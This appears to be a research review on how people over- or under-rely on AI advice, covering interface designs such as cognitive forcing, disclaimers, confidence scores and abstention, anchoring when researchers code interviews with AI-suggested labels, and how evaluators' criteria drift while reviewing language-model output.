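Forcing makes it slower to accept an answer without thinking, but designers can also make answers quicker to check. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) tested this in five studies with a total of 731 people. Poonsiriwong and colleagues report that explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the task. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, a review of research on AI errors, describe the task as solving mazes with a simulated AI. Finding the way out of a large maze takes a long time, but if the AI draws its route, anyone can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. In a very small maze, the drawn route saves hardly any work.

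People might skip a check if it takes more time than it saves. Suppose an AI is wrong one time in ten, and fixing an accepted mistake takes 30 minutes. If someone accepts every answer, fixing the mistakes takes an average of three minutes per answer. A one-minute check that catches every mistake therefore saves time, but a five-minute check does not. Mistakes in medicine do far more harm than the loss of 30 minutes, but a doctor with a full waiting room still has limited time for checking. If people skip checks for this reason, making the check shorter will help more than telling them to be more careful.

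*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested whether partial explanations reduce overreliance on AI by making people work out the rest themselves. In two experiments, with 264 and 210 people, participants looked for the shortest path through a network or corrected spelling and grammar. They saw an AI solution with a full explanation, a partial one or none. Partial explanations reduced overreliance compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more.

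This looks inconsistent with the experiments in which a language model's explanation made people accept more wrong answers. The results probably differ because of what each explanation lets people check. They can see whether a drawn path exists on the network, but checking a chatbot's diagnosis, as Sánchez noted, takes much of the reasoning needed to reach one. Similarly, Blanchard and colleagues find that source citations tend to reduce reliance on wrong answers by making them easier to check, whereas an explanation can make an answer feel complete without making it easier to evaluate. Even a source helps only if it can reveal the mistake, and the passages that misled the dermatologists often could not.

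### Disclaimers, highlighted words and implied answers

Chatbots often display a permanent reminder that they can make mistakes. In a randomized experiment with 400 online workers, *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared such a disclaimer with two more elaborate interface changes. Each person answered two hard questions from a law-school admission test and estimated the number of beans or sweets in two jars. They answered alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. For the law-school questions, the researchers made the advice right half the time.

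One group saw the ordinary advice, and another saw the same advice with a reminder to verify it. For a third group, the screen highlighted words to show the model's uncertainty. A language model gives each possible next piece of text a probability, and the highlighting was red where the chosen piece had a probability below about 37% and pink where it was between about 37% and 61%. The last group read an argument for the AI's answer that didn't state the answer, so they had to work out which option it supported.

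| Law-school questions | RAIR | RSR | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary advice | 66% | 44% | 10 points |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 56% | 27 points |
| Highlighted words | 52% | 62% | 14 points |
| Implied answer | 58% | 63% | 21 points |

These RSR figures can't be compared with those from other studies, because Bo and colleagues also counted it as overreliance when someone swapped one wrong answer for another, and only 36% of the first answers were right.

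Highlighting is the clearest example of a feature that can lower reliance on good and bad advice alike. People accepted 18 points less of the bad advice and 14 points less of the good. Those who saw the highlighting also rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful than those who saw the ordinary version did. The probabilities behind the highlighting are also a poor guide to truth. A model may give "roughly" a low probability only because "about" would have fit equally well, and give a false number a high probability.

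The disclaimer was the only change that significantly improved the ratio between the rates at which people accepted good and bad advice, and it took almost no extra time. But the researchers tested this ratio 12 times across the two tasks and several definitions of reliance, so one significant result could easily be luck. The disclaimer did not significantly improve the ratio on the jar task, and no change significantly improved final accuracy on either task.

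A general warning repeated under every answer probably can't help people identify which answers are wrong. It can only work by prompting them to check, and they may stop noticing it, as Bo and colleagues acknowledge. Blanchard and colleagues conclude that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they reviewed. In one study they cite, the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. Descriptions of where a particular AI tends to fail did better, improving error detection and appropriate reliance in three areas. For example, a radiologist who knows that a system often mistakes scars for tumours can check more carefully when it flags a tumour.

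For the jars, the last group saw the AI's measurements and reasoning but had to do the final calculation themselves. The share of people who moved more than halfway towards the advice fell from 80% to 45% when the advice was good and from 61% to 45% when it was bad. They were less likely to use the advice but no better at choosing when to use it, although the change in the ratio was not statistically significant. Relative to the time they took on their first answer, they spent nearly twice as long on the advice as the group with ordinary advice. Many probably decided that the calculation wasn't worth the effort.

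Bo and colleagues also found that, on the law-school questions, people's self-reported confidence rose more after they had wrongly followed or rejected the advice than after they had made the right choice. An interface that asks users to go by how certain they feel may therefore make them worse at judging when to follow the advice.

### Confidence scores

Unlike a fixed disclaimer, a confidence score can vary from answer to answer. Scores are well calibrated if, for example, answers scored at 80% are right 80% of the time. *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when confidence and accuracy do not match. In the study, 184 members of the public were given 20 logic puzzles. They answered alone, then saw a simulated AI's answer labelled as high, medium or low confidence. The AI was right on ten puzzles.

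The confidence label was helpful on eight puzzles, showing high confidence in a right answer or low confidence in a wrong one. It was misleading on seven, showing the reverse, and showed medium confidence on the other five. The advice raised accuracy by 20 percentage points on the puzzles with helpful labels and by 2 points on those with misleading ones.

Based on the published odds ratios, people accepted an estimated 63% of the AI's good corrections when it showed high confidence, and gave up a right answer for about 33% of its wrong ones. When it showed low confidence, the figures were about 17% and 13%. People therefore responded more to the confidence label than to the quality of the advice. When the labels were helpful, marking good advice as high confidence and bad advice as low, people accepted good advice about 50 percentage points more often than bad. When the labels were misleading,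 they accepted bad advice about twice as often as good.

The experiment exaggerates the effect of a real score. The helpful labels revealed whether the AI was right, whereas a well-calibrated score of 80% still accompanies a wrong answer one time in five. The misleading labels were also worse than those of most real systems. Everyone saw the same puzzles in the same order, so some of the difference may come from the puzzles. But the basic finding is believable, so a hospital should check a system's scores on its own patients before displaying them, because a score that was accurate where the developers tested it may be wrong for a different population or scanner.

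People's own confidence can also be miscalibrated, as the fact-checkers' was. *Are You Really Sure?* (2024) describes an experiment that corrected this in some participants. When these participants disagreed with the AI, they chose the more confident answer, whether theirs or the AI's, more often than other participants did. Their final accuracy was not significantly higher, perhaps because better calibration had also improved their first answers and left fewer errors for the AI to correct.

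### Explanations and pauses that depend on trust

Most designs show every user the same thing, but *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) changed the screen according to how much the person trusted the AI at that moment. Laypeople answered school science questions, and doctors recruited online chose diagnoses for synthetic patients from a list of four conditions. Each version of the experiment had 30 laypeople or 20 doctors. Everyone worked through 30 problems, first alone and then with a simulated AI that was right about 71% of the time in its well-calibrated version. After each problem, they learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

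When the doctors' trust was high, they accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its right diagnoses, compared with 40% at other times. Higher trust made them accept more of the AI's advice, whether it was right or wrong, so a design that always encourages caution would help when trust is high but do harm when it is low.

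The adaptive version gave reasons for the AI's answer when trust was low and reasons against it when trust was high. This reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38% and improved accuracy by up to 20%. Language-model explanations tend to make people accept more advice, whether it is right or wrong, so this design uses them to support the AI's answer only when people are accepting too little. Forced pauses when trust was high also reduced overreliance, but pauses when trust was low did not reduce underreliance, probably because more time to think gives someone who doubts the AI no new reason to believe it.

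Trust may be hard to measure in a clinic. Srinivasan and Thomason could not infer it accurately enough from how people responded to the advice, so doctors would have to keep reporting it. The participants' trust also followed the AI's record, because they saw the right answer after every problem. A doctor who waits months for an outcome, or never learns it, may trust the AI for reasons that have little to do with its accuracy. The results are promising, but they come from 20 doctors per version and synthetic patients, so they need repeating in real clinical work.

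### AI that sometimes gives no advice

An AI can also withhold its advice in some cases, which researchers call abstention. If it abstains where it is likely to be wrong, people see fewer bad suggestions. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (October 2026), Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues tested whether abstention also changes how people respond to the advice they do receive. In their experiment, participants made a series of personal finance decisions. One group always received advice. For the other, the AI abstained in some cases, which the researchers picked at random so that the remaining advice would be no better than the first group's.

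Having the AI sometimes withhold advice made people who considered themselves knowledgeable about finance more likely to accept the advice they did get, while other participants tended to accept less. According to the researchers, confident people have to make an effort to reconcile each recommendation with their own view, and fewer recommendations mean less of this work. Self-described experts who always received advice accepted less and less of it over time, and withholding some advice slowed this decline.

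The advice in the experiment was always sound, so accepting more of it was an improvement, and exploratory results suggest that the self-described experts also became more accurate. But RSR can't be calculated without bad advice, and the same people might have become just as willing to accept mistakes. Their expertise was also self-reported. Radiologists may have better grounds for their confidence, although abstention might reduce the underreliance found among those who read knee scans and chest X-rays.

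A hospital that used abstention would need the screen to show when the AI had abstained on a difficult image, because readers could mistake a blank display for a clean result. In the eye-tracking study of mammograms, experienced readers missed more cancers when the AI had left them unmarked.

### Analyses built step by step

Designers can present a language model's analysis complete or have the user build it with the AI. Ma, Jazmati and colleagues compared the two in *ChatGPT, what am I missing?* (September 2026), using an exercise on humanitarian negotiation, in which aid organizations bargain for things such as access to people in need. The 800 participants were online workers who were not recruited for negotiation experience. They prepared for a negotiation from 15 documents, then answered questions about it after losing access to the AI.

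One group had only the documents and another also had an ordinary chatbot. Two more groups had a framework that professional negotiators use to identify where the parties agree, what interests lie behind their stated positions and what their own side cannot concede. The AI had already filled in the framework for one of these groups. The other group started with an empty framework and decided what to explore while the AI filled it in.

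People with the framework covered the most of what a good preparation should include, followed by those with the chatbot and then those without AI. The complete and step-by-step versions led to similar coverage. Those who built the analysis step by step asked for more kinds of analysis and found the work easier, perhaps because absorbing a long finished document also takes effort.

The framework didn't improve participants' coverage of the risks in a proposed deal, and they seldom asked the AI to verify or challenge the analysis. People can apparently engage with the content of an analysis they build with an AI without checking it. Coverage is different from accuracy, though, and the study included no planted mistakes for participants to find.

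A small study of professionals gives some idea of the drawbacks of closer involvement. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) observed 20 designers, product managers, software engineers and data scientists working with an AI agent that ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Participants had 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company. The data did not record who had left, as participants could read in the instructions, so they had to construct a substitute.

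Left to itself, the agent made a serious mistake. It might, for example, define likely leavers by their working patterns and then use the same patterns to predict them. The model then appears more than 90% accurate, but it is only reproducing the definition the agent gave it. Eleven of the 15 participants who submitted a trained model had this flaw in their work. Those with more data-science expertise more often broke the task into parts and questioned the agent's assumptions. Participants who delegated more finished more of their work, but they understood it less well and were more likely to submit an invalid solution. The study did not assign people to ways of working, so greater expertise may explain much of the better understanding among participants who were more involved.

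### Choosing a design for expert work

Most of these results come from online participants working on puzzles, meals and exam questions. The main evidence from professionals comes from the clinicians who responded to flags in emergencies, the small groups of doctors in the trust experiment and the 20 people who worked with an agent. The effects could be weaker in experts, because they know more about the case, or stronger, because they know enough to make use of a pause.

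The best design also depends on which mistake the users already make. Inexperienced radiologists who follow most wrong suggestions on mammograms may benefit from having to commit to an answer before they see the AI's. The radiologists who rejected most of the good advice on knee scans would probably gain nothing from a warning, and might reject even more. They would benefit more from something that makes good advice easier to recognise, such as a confidence score that has proved accurate on their own hospital's scans.

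The meal experiment gives a rough estimate of when forcing is worthwhile. Forcing lowered accuracy by about 5 points where the AI was right and raised it by 19 where the AI was wrong. The two effects balance when the AI is wrong in 5 ÷ (5 + 19), or about 21%, of cases. If the AI is more accurate than that, forcing would reduce the number of right answers. But if following the AI into a mistake does ten times as much harm as missing its help, forcing is worthwhile once the AI is wrong in about 3% of cases. Nobody knows whether the effects would be the same size for doctors, but a hospital could make the same calculation with figures from its own staff.

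Interface changes can also take up experts' time. The radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment spent less than three minutes on each patient, so an idle wait of 30 seconds would add at least a sixth to their work. The wait would add much less if they could read the image in the meantime. Asking for a first answer adds little time if the radiologist would have formed one anyway, and it provides the record needed for RAIR and RSR. Designs that make people reconstruct the AI's answer seem a poor choice for busy experts, since the online workers who had to do this in the jar task spent longer on the advice and used it less when it was good.

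Quicker checks avoid much of this trade-off. A mark on the scan showing what the AI responded to, or a link to the relevant sentence of a guideline, can save time when the AI is right and expose some of its mistakes when it is wrong. These features still need testing on cases where the AI is convincingly wrong, and for long enough to see whether people keep using them. Tests also need to include correct advice and count how often people reject suggestions that would have fixed their mistakes, because a test with only wrong advice will favour whichever design makes people most reluctant to listen.

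## Researchers who code interviews with AI-suggested labels

Most of the interface experiments had an answer key, so researchers could count how much good advice people rejected. Social scientists who analyse interviews usually don't have one. They attach short labels, called codes, to passages in the transcripts, then group the codes into themes. A codebook defines each code and gives rules for when it applies. Some researchers start with a codebook, while others build one as they read.

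Suppose a man says in an interview about Covid vaccines, "I got the shot so I wouldn't bring it home to my mother." The codebook has one code for wanting to avoid the virus and another for the influence of family. One coder might choose the first, another the second, and a third both. The codebook has no rule for people who worry about infecting a relative, so rereading the sentence won't settle which choice is right. The researchers could add a rule, but they will find other passages that the codebook doesn't cover.

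Two careful coders can read a passage differently without either making a mistake, as Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) argue in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*. Coders who follow a mechanical rule, such as counting a keyword, agree perfectly, but the rule misses much of what the researcher wants to measure. Rules that leave more to the coder's judgement capture more of the meaning but lead to more disagreement.

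Three PhD students coded 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies without discussing difficult cases, and had 13 language models code the same texts. Recent models agreed with the students about as often as the students agreed with each other. The models also tended to disagree about the same texts as the students did. Clarifying a vague codebook increased agreement among the students and between students and models. Disagreement between a coder and a model is therefore weak evidence that either is wrong.

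### Four policy experts and GPT-4

In *The LLM Effect*, Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024) tested how a model's suggestions affect experts who code interviews. Four specialists in international policy analysed hour-long interviews about AI policy in India, partly with help from GPT-4.

The experts began by listing the topics in a first set of interviews. Two worked without GPT-4's help and listed 14 and 21 topics. The other two had GPT-4's list of 22 topics and its labels on the transcripts, and they listed 14 and 12. They mostly grouped or removed GPT-4's topics instead of adding their own. When each pair merged its lists, the unaided pair had 27 topics and the aided pair had 12.

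All four then agreed on a final list of 20 topics. GPT-4 had missed five of them: civil society advocacy, transportation, policy institutions, policing and surveillance, and academia. Choi and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 overlooks subtle topics that seldom come up. That explanation fits transportation, which accounted for 1.8% of the first set of interviews, but not civil society advocacy, which accounted for 16.4%.

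A shorter list isn't necessarily worse, since some topics may overlap. Each group also had only two experts, and each expert worked from an assigned interview, so differences between the people or the interviews could explain part of the gap. The lack of new topics is more worrying, because someone who only edits a list is unlikely to notice what it leaves out.

The experts then applied the 20 topics to the paragraphs of four other interviews. Each expert labelled one interview alone and another with GPT-4's labels already in place to check and correct. The table shows their agreement with GPT-4 as Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

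| Expert | Agreement alone | Agreement with suggestions | Words per minute alone | Words per minute with suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 110 | 130 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.71 | 92 | 215 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 87 | 330 |
| 4 | 0.29 | 0.84 | 251 | 208 |

Choi and colleagues report that the experts' average speed rose from 96 to 225 words a minute with the suggestions. They left out the fourth expert, who was interrupted and was slower with the suggestions. With all four included, the average rose from 135 to 221. The other three experts' gains ranged from 18% to almost fourfold, so the suggestions probably saved time, but the study can't show how much.

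GPT-4's labels had a precision of 44.0% (the share that unaided experts also assigned) and a recall of 57.7% (the share of those experts' labels that GPT-4 also assigned). The same labels had a precision of 71.4% and a recall of 79.5% when measured against the experts who had seen GPT-4's suggestions. Choi and colleagues conclude that the experts anchored on the suggestions. Four people are too few to estimate the effect reliably, but agreement was higher with suggestions for every expert and every interview.

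The experts also talked through their decisions as they worked. Those who saw GPT-4's suggestions questioned its broad labels at first but became more comfortable with them over time. They may have anchored on the labels or found them reasonable.

### Crowd workers who took the suggestions

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, ran a much larger experiment with 410 online workers. The main material was 200 excerpts from group conversations in New York about Covid and vaccines. Five people coded each excerpt using a codebook of 20 labels, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it.

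Some workers saw no suggestions. Others saw GPT-4's suggested labels below the excerpt, the same labels with a note that they came from AI, or the labels already highlighted among the answer options.

People took an average of 54 seconds per excerpt without suggestions and between 66 and 79 seconds with them, though part of the increase may come from an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were. People with suggestions reported more confidence in their answers and a better understanding of the task, but they failed basic comprehension checks about as often as people without suggestions.

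Without suggestions, the majority vote included about 40% of the labels GPT-4 chose. With suggestions, it included 81% to 87%, depending on how the screen displayed them. Highlighting the labels in advance had a particularly strong effect on unanimity, with all five people agreeing on 38% of GPT-4's labels, compared with 8% without suggestions.

Seeing AI suggestions could change what a researcher reports about the community. The codebook had three labels for people's inner motivations, one of which was basing decisions on data. Unaided coders applied that label to four excerpts, making it the rarest of the three. Coders who saw suggestions below the text applied it to 19, making it tied for second most common.

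### Scoring a model against labels it influenced

Researchers who want a model to do their coding usually compare its labels with human ones first. If the people who made the human labels had seen the model's suggestions, the comparison is circular. A common score for it is F1, which combines precision and recall in one number from 0 to 1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

In a hypothetical study, coders working alone apply a label to 40 of 100 passages. The model also applies it to 40 passages, including 20 that the coders labelled. Precision and recall are both 50%, so F1 is 0.50.

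Now suppose the coders see the model's labels and side with the model in half of the disagreements. They add the label to 10 of the 20 passages that only the model had labelled, and remove it from 10 of the 20 that only the coders had labelled. They still label 40 passages, but 30 now match the model's. F1 rises to 0.75, although the model is no better than before.

A model that labelled 40 passages at random would match the coders' labels on about 16 of them. The table shows what would happen if the coders deferred to this model just as often.

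| | Useful model | Random model |
|---|---|---|
| Matching labels before coders see suggestions | 20 of 40 | 16 of 40 |
| F1 before | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Matching labels after coders see suggestions | 30 of 40 | 28 of 40 |
| F1 after | 0.75 | 0.70 |

Coders would probably reject more of the random suggestions, but the example shows how a high score can come from deference instead of accuracy. When coders and model apply the same number of labels, the new score is:

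New F1 = old F1 + share of disagreements settled in the model's favour × (1 − old F1)

In the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 against unaided labels and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. By this formula, coders would produce roughly that increase if they settled 60% of their disagreements with GPT-4 in its favour. The score for Llama 3.1 70B, a model with downloadable weights, rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same comparison.

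Seeing the same suggestions also makes coders agree more with each other. Researchers often report such agreement as a sign that their codebook is clear, but here it could come from the suggestions alone.

### When moving towards the model is a correction

Coders who change their labels to match a model's may be correcting mistakes. Someone choosing from 20 labels for every excerpt will overlook some that apply, and a suggestion can remind them of one. A majority vote can make these omissions more common. If each of five coders independently notices a label in 40% of the excerpts where it applies, at least three of them will notice it in only about 32%. The count of four excerpts about data, made without suggestions, may therefore have been too low.

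*WhoSaidIt* (2026) provides some direct evidence of omissions. Annotators labelled more than 10,000 items by attributes of the speaker, and saw a model's answers only after making their own first judgement. An expert then reviewed items on which the annotators and the model disagreed. The labels the annotators had assigned were nearly always right, with precision above 0.9 for eight of the nine labels, but recall was often only about 0.5. For example, they had missed the label "vegetarian" for an Italian sentence meaning "This doesn't look vegetarian!", which the model had caught.

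The annotators had not yet seen the suggestions, so they could not have anchored on them. But the review covered only disputed items, where omissions would be more common than in the whole collection. The expert also used refined guidelines, so some of the original labels may have been reasonable under the old ones.

An audit in Zhao and Liu (2025), *A Confidence–Diversity Framework for Calibrating AI Judgement in Accessible Qualitative Coding Tasks*, appears to support correction much more strongly. Three experts reviewed 266 cases in which AI models had disagreed with the original human codes, and sided with the majority of eight models in 87.6% of them.

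Zhao and Liu call this review independent, but they do not say the experts were blind to which code came from a person and which from AI. They mention blinding only for a separate random sample, where the reviewers did not know "model identity". Experts who knew that most of the models favoured one answer may have deferred to it. The material was also limited to 71 passages from interviews with four people, and Zhao and Liu acknowledge that the categories were easy for language models.

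In *Agreement Is Not Quality* (Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues, 2026), three trained coders and five language models applied a 72-item codebook to messages that teachers had sent to an AI platform. An education researcher who had taken no part in the coding then judged pairs of code sets without knowing who or what had produced them. The researcher's preferences split almost evenly between human and model codes, 51.5% to 48.5%.

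A comparison that treated the human coders' codes as correct would have made the models look clearly worse. On a scale from 0 (no shared codes) to 1 (identical codes), the models' codes overlapped with the human coders' by 0.30 on average, while the human coders' overlapped with each other's by 0.52. But for several codes, the judge rejected an interpretation that the human coders shared and preferred the models'. The coders had discussed their decisions over three practice rounds, which may have given them shared habits as well as a shared understanding. One judge's preferences can't establish which codes are correct either, but they are better evidence than a comparison that assumes the human codes are right.

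The two audits used different tasks and models, so blinding may not explain why one was so much more favourable to AI. Still, the blind result suggests that on a difficult codebook, coders who side with the model in most disagreements will replace good interpretations as well as bad ones. They gain only if they can tell which suggestions to accept. The GPT-4 models that Choi and Schroeder tested were also older than most of those in the blind comparison, and coders may have had less reason to defer to them.

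### Students who rejected some suggestions

An earlier experiment suggests that coders can remain critical of AI suggestions. In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media*, Beck, Lee and colleagues (2021) asked 21 social science students to judge whether tweets supported, opposed or merely mentioned government measures against Covid, or were unrelated to them. The suggestions came from a version of BERT, a small language model that predates chatbots, trained on 200 tweets labelled by experts.

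On a set of control tweets, students without suggestions agreed with the experts' labels 71% of the time, compared with 91% for students who saw suggestions from a fixed model and 83% for those whose model adapted to their answers. Both groups with suggestions accepted about 70% of them in the first and second rounds. Beck and colleagues take this stable rate as a sign that the students had not begun to trust the model blindly.

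The students' high accuracy on the control tweets shows that they followed good suggestions, but it hardly tests whether they resisted bad ones. Those tweets came from the same 200 that the researchers used to develop the model, and 94% to 97% of the model's suggestions for them were right.

The model was right on 68% of the tweets held back from its training. A student who accepted every correct suggestion and rejected every wrong one would have accepted about 70%, but so would a student who rejected three in ten at random. The researchers removed the data of one student who had accepted almost every suggestion, spending less than a second on each tweet. This was a sensible way to protect the dataset, but it excluded the clearest case of a student who didn't check the suggestions.

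Some of the model's mistakes were easy to spot, such as classifying a tweet about Naomi Campbell wearing a protective suit on a trip as a comment on government measures. Newer models may make mistakes that are more plausible and harder to reject. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (2026) cites a study in which wrong suggestions from a language model lowered annotators' accuracy.

None of these studies directly tested whether the AI's suggestions anchored coders or corrected their mistakes. In such a test, an expert would look at passages that aided and unaided coders had labelled differently and choose between the labels without knowing their source.

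### Who decides what a passage means

Qualitative researchers often regard interpretation as what makes the work theirs. In *Not a Collaborator or a Supervisor, but an Assistant*, Puranik, Chen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 of them about three ways of coding. Seven preferred to code without AI, five preferred to review codes suggested by AI, and four preferred to code first and have AI check the result.

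Seven of the 16 liked that last arrangement least. Some thought it would make extra work because they would have to check the AI's corrections. Others felt it put the AI above them. "I do not want the AI to check my work," one said. But another participant favoured it because doing the first analysis gave a stronger sense of owning the results.

These preferences raise a concern about anchoring. Researchers who approve or reject an AI's codes have the final say and may feel in control, but the crowd workers also had the final say, and they adopted most of the suggestions while feeling more confident. Coding first better protects a researcher's own interpretation, but more people disliked it. The 16 researchers stated these preferences after trying a prototype that displayed AI-generated themes, so they might act differently in a real project.

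In *Human–AI Collaborative Inductive Thematic Analysis*, Nyaaba, Min and colleagues (2026) recorded what three experienced researchers did with an AI's codes. The researchers used a custom GPT to analyse interviews about teacher education in Ghana, then revised its output with tracked changes. They reworded and deleted codes, rejected interpretations, added material and explained their decisions in comments.

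One researcher replaced the category "Professional (dis)engagement" with "Professional challenges" because the lecturer in the interview was still working, though under strain. Another changed "signals ethical concern" to "unprofessional", a more familiar term for the behaviour. The third rewrote a neutral description of extra time and effort as "emotional labor and professional strain". The new wording may capture something the AI missed, or it may attribute to the speaker a feeling from the researcher's own experience of teaching.

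The three researchers made 15, 15 and 8 substantive changes. Only five of the 38 were insertions, and some of those may have been supporting quotations instead of new codes. Choi's policy experts also mostly edited the list they had received. Nyaaba and colleagues conclude that the researchers kept authority over the interpretation, and the changes show they were willing to overrule the AI. But nobody coded the same interviews without the AI, so the study can't show which codes the researchers would have created themselves, or whether they kept a code because they agreed with it or because it was already there.

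### Coding a sample before seeing any suggestion

Researchers can learn more about how they would have coded the material alone by coding some of it before they see the AI's labels. This is a form of cognitive forcing, and it also helps reveal codes the model missed.

Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *TACT*, make this part of a procedure for analysing large collections of text with three language models. It works in four steps:

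1. The models independently propose codes, and another model merges them into a draft codebook.
2. Before seeing any of this, researchers code a random 10% of the material themselves, with a minimum of 50 items and a maximum of 150.
3. The researchers compare their codes with the draft, check the quoted evidence and approve a final codebook.
4. The models apply the codebook to everything, and the researchers code a second random sample without seeing the models' answers.

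The second sample avoids the circular scoring that inflated GPT-4's results, because the people who label it have not seen the model's labels. It also records human judgements that the suggestions for those items could not have influenced.

The researchers tried the procedure on 256 discussions about a programming assistant. Two of them coded 50 discussions first and found no code that the models had missed. On the second sample, they agreed closely with the models' combined answers, with a kappa of 0.79 for the basic version and 0.85 for one with extra checks. The models were from 2026 and might have missed fewer topics than GPT-4, which Choi's experts used.

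Choudhuri and colleagues acknowledge that both coders had helped design the procedure. The coders also coded the second sample with a codebook they had approved after seeing the models' proposals. Their agreement with the models shows that the models applied the codebook much as they did, but not that people working alone would have written the same one. For a more independent check, the researchers compared the models' coding with labels that another team had assigned by hand in 2023. The F1 score was 0.71 to 0.72, though some mismatches arose because the models used finer categories.

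A small sample can miss rare topics. If a topic appears in 2% of passages, about as often as transportation did in the policy interviews, a random sample of 50 has a 64% chance of including it at least once, and a sample of 150 has a 95% chance. Even then, one mention may not prompt the coder to create a code. Rare codes are also hard to score, because a code that applies to 4% of passages will appear only about twice in a sample of 50. High agreement across the whole codebook can hide poor performance on the one code a study is about.

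Coding a sample first also doesn't prevent researchers from anchoring on the AI's labels when they review the rest. Nakamura and colleagues suggest coding a small random sample by hand, then focusing further review on texts where several models disagree. This helps find ambiguous passages but not mistakes that all the models share. Choudhuri and colleagues cite a study by Kohli in which nine AI judges made such similar errors that they provided about as much information as two independent ones. Some of the review should therefore cover randomly chosen passages, including those on which the models agree.

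Coding a first sample without seeing the AI's labels may suit researchers who don't want AI checking their work, because they can use their own codes to check the AI's. They still have to decide which code is right when the two differ, and the omissions in *WhoSaidIt* suggest that the AI's will sometimes be right.

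## People whose standards change while they refine a model's output

Researchers who code interviews may apply the same codebook differently once they have seen a model's labels. People who repeatedly review a model's output can also change the standard they judge it by. A physician who rejects a chatbot's first three drafts of a patient leaflet and accepts the fourth may have got a better leaflet, or may now want something different from what they first asked for.

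In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) saw standards change among nine people who build software with language models. GPT-3.5 Turbo had picked out up to three well-known names from each of 100 tweets and described each name in a sentence. Participants had up to 40 minutes to set up automatic checks on these outputs with a tool called EvalGen. They chose criteria in plain language, often from GPT-4's suggestions, and marked outputs as good or bad. GPT-4 wrote several checks for each criterion, and EvalGen kept the ones that best matched the person's grades.

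This works well only if the grades reflect a settled standard. The participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but often discovered their criteria only by grading. One who had started with the criteria said that everyone should have to look at 20 examples first. The two who graded first found it useful, but people who began this way still refined their criteria as they graded more. Shankar and colleagues call such changes criteria drift.

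Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they came across a new kind of bad output. In a later study of expert reviewers, *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2026), a dietitian read an AI answer that recommended the paleo diet and carb cycling for weight loss, then added a criterion that ruled out both.

People also reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of EvalGen's users at first rejected any output in which an extracted name was not a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to accept those in which most of the names were proper nouns. Suppose all the names are proper nouns in 60 of 100 outputs, and most are in another 25. Changing the requirement from "all" to "most" would raise the pass rate from 60% to 85% without any improvement in the model.

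People can word a criterion the same way and mean different things by it. Two participants wanted no hashtags in the output. For a tweet containing "#Nike", one wanted the model to leave out Nike entirely, while the other wanted "Nike" without the symbol. EvalGen gave both the same check, which tested only for the symbol and so matched only the second person's grades. The first person had worked out the stricter meaning only after grading several outputs.

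Consistent grades don't prove that a standard is stable. One participant twice marked an output as bad just to be consistent with earlier grades, even though they didn't think it was bad.

Shankar and colleagues doubt that the criteria would have settled with more time, because people were adapting them to what the model produced. They compare this to teachers who revise a marking scheme as they discover their students' common mistakes. A 40-minute session can't show whether the changes would have slowed down. Even if they had, a new model could make new kinds of mistakes and lead people to change their criteria again.

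### Learning, narrowing and the passage of time

Someone who changes a criterion while refining a model's output may have discovered what they wanted all along. The outputs may also have narrowed their attention to what those outputs contained. Or their ratings may have shifted for reasons unrelated to the model, such as mood or practice with the rating scale. All three can happen in the same person, but they leave different evidence.

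| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The person learns what they wanted | They can justify the new criterion without referring to the model, and still apply it to a different model's outputs |
| The outputs narrow their attention | People who see different outputs end up with different criteria, and restore neglected ones when reminded of them |
| Ratings shift with time | Ratings of an unchanged item shift just as much among people who see no outputs in between |

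Which standard to trust depends on why it changed. If people are learning, the later standard is probably better. If their attention has narrowed, the earlier list may contain something important that they have stopped looking for. A general shift in ratings is no reason to prefer either standard, but it can make a model seem to have improved.

### Dietitians and maths teachers before and after reading AI answers

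Szymanski and colleagues asked five dietitians and five maths teachers to write criteria for judging AI answers to requests in their own fields, such as dietary advice for someone with Crohn's disease or a hint for a student stuck on an equation. For each request, the experts spent about ten minutes writing criteria before they saw any answers. They then spent about 15 minutes reading answers from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and revised or added criteria.

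Before reading the answers, the experts drew on professional knowledge. One dietitian, for instance, set limits on added sugar and minimum amounts of fibre and protein for a breakfast cereal. After reading the answers, the experts paid more attention to presentation. The table shows the average number of criteria per dietitian on some of the topics.

| Topic | Written before reading | Added or revised after reading |
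|---|---|---|
| Easy to understand | 0 | 4.2 |
| Visual formatting | 0 | 1.4 |
| Safety of the diet | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Advice suited to the person | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| Follow-up questions | 2.6 | 0.6 |

Szymanski and colleagues suggest that the answers may have narrowed the experts' focus, leading to the smaller numbers on some topics. But the right-hand column counts only criteria the dietitians added or revised. Someone who had already listed asking follow-up questions as a criterion had no reason to list it again, so the lower figure doesn't show that they stopped caring about it.

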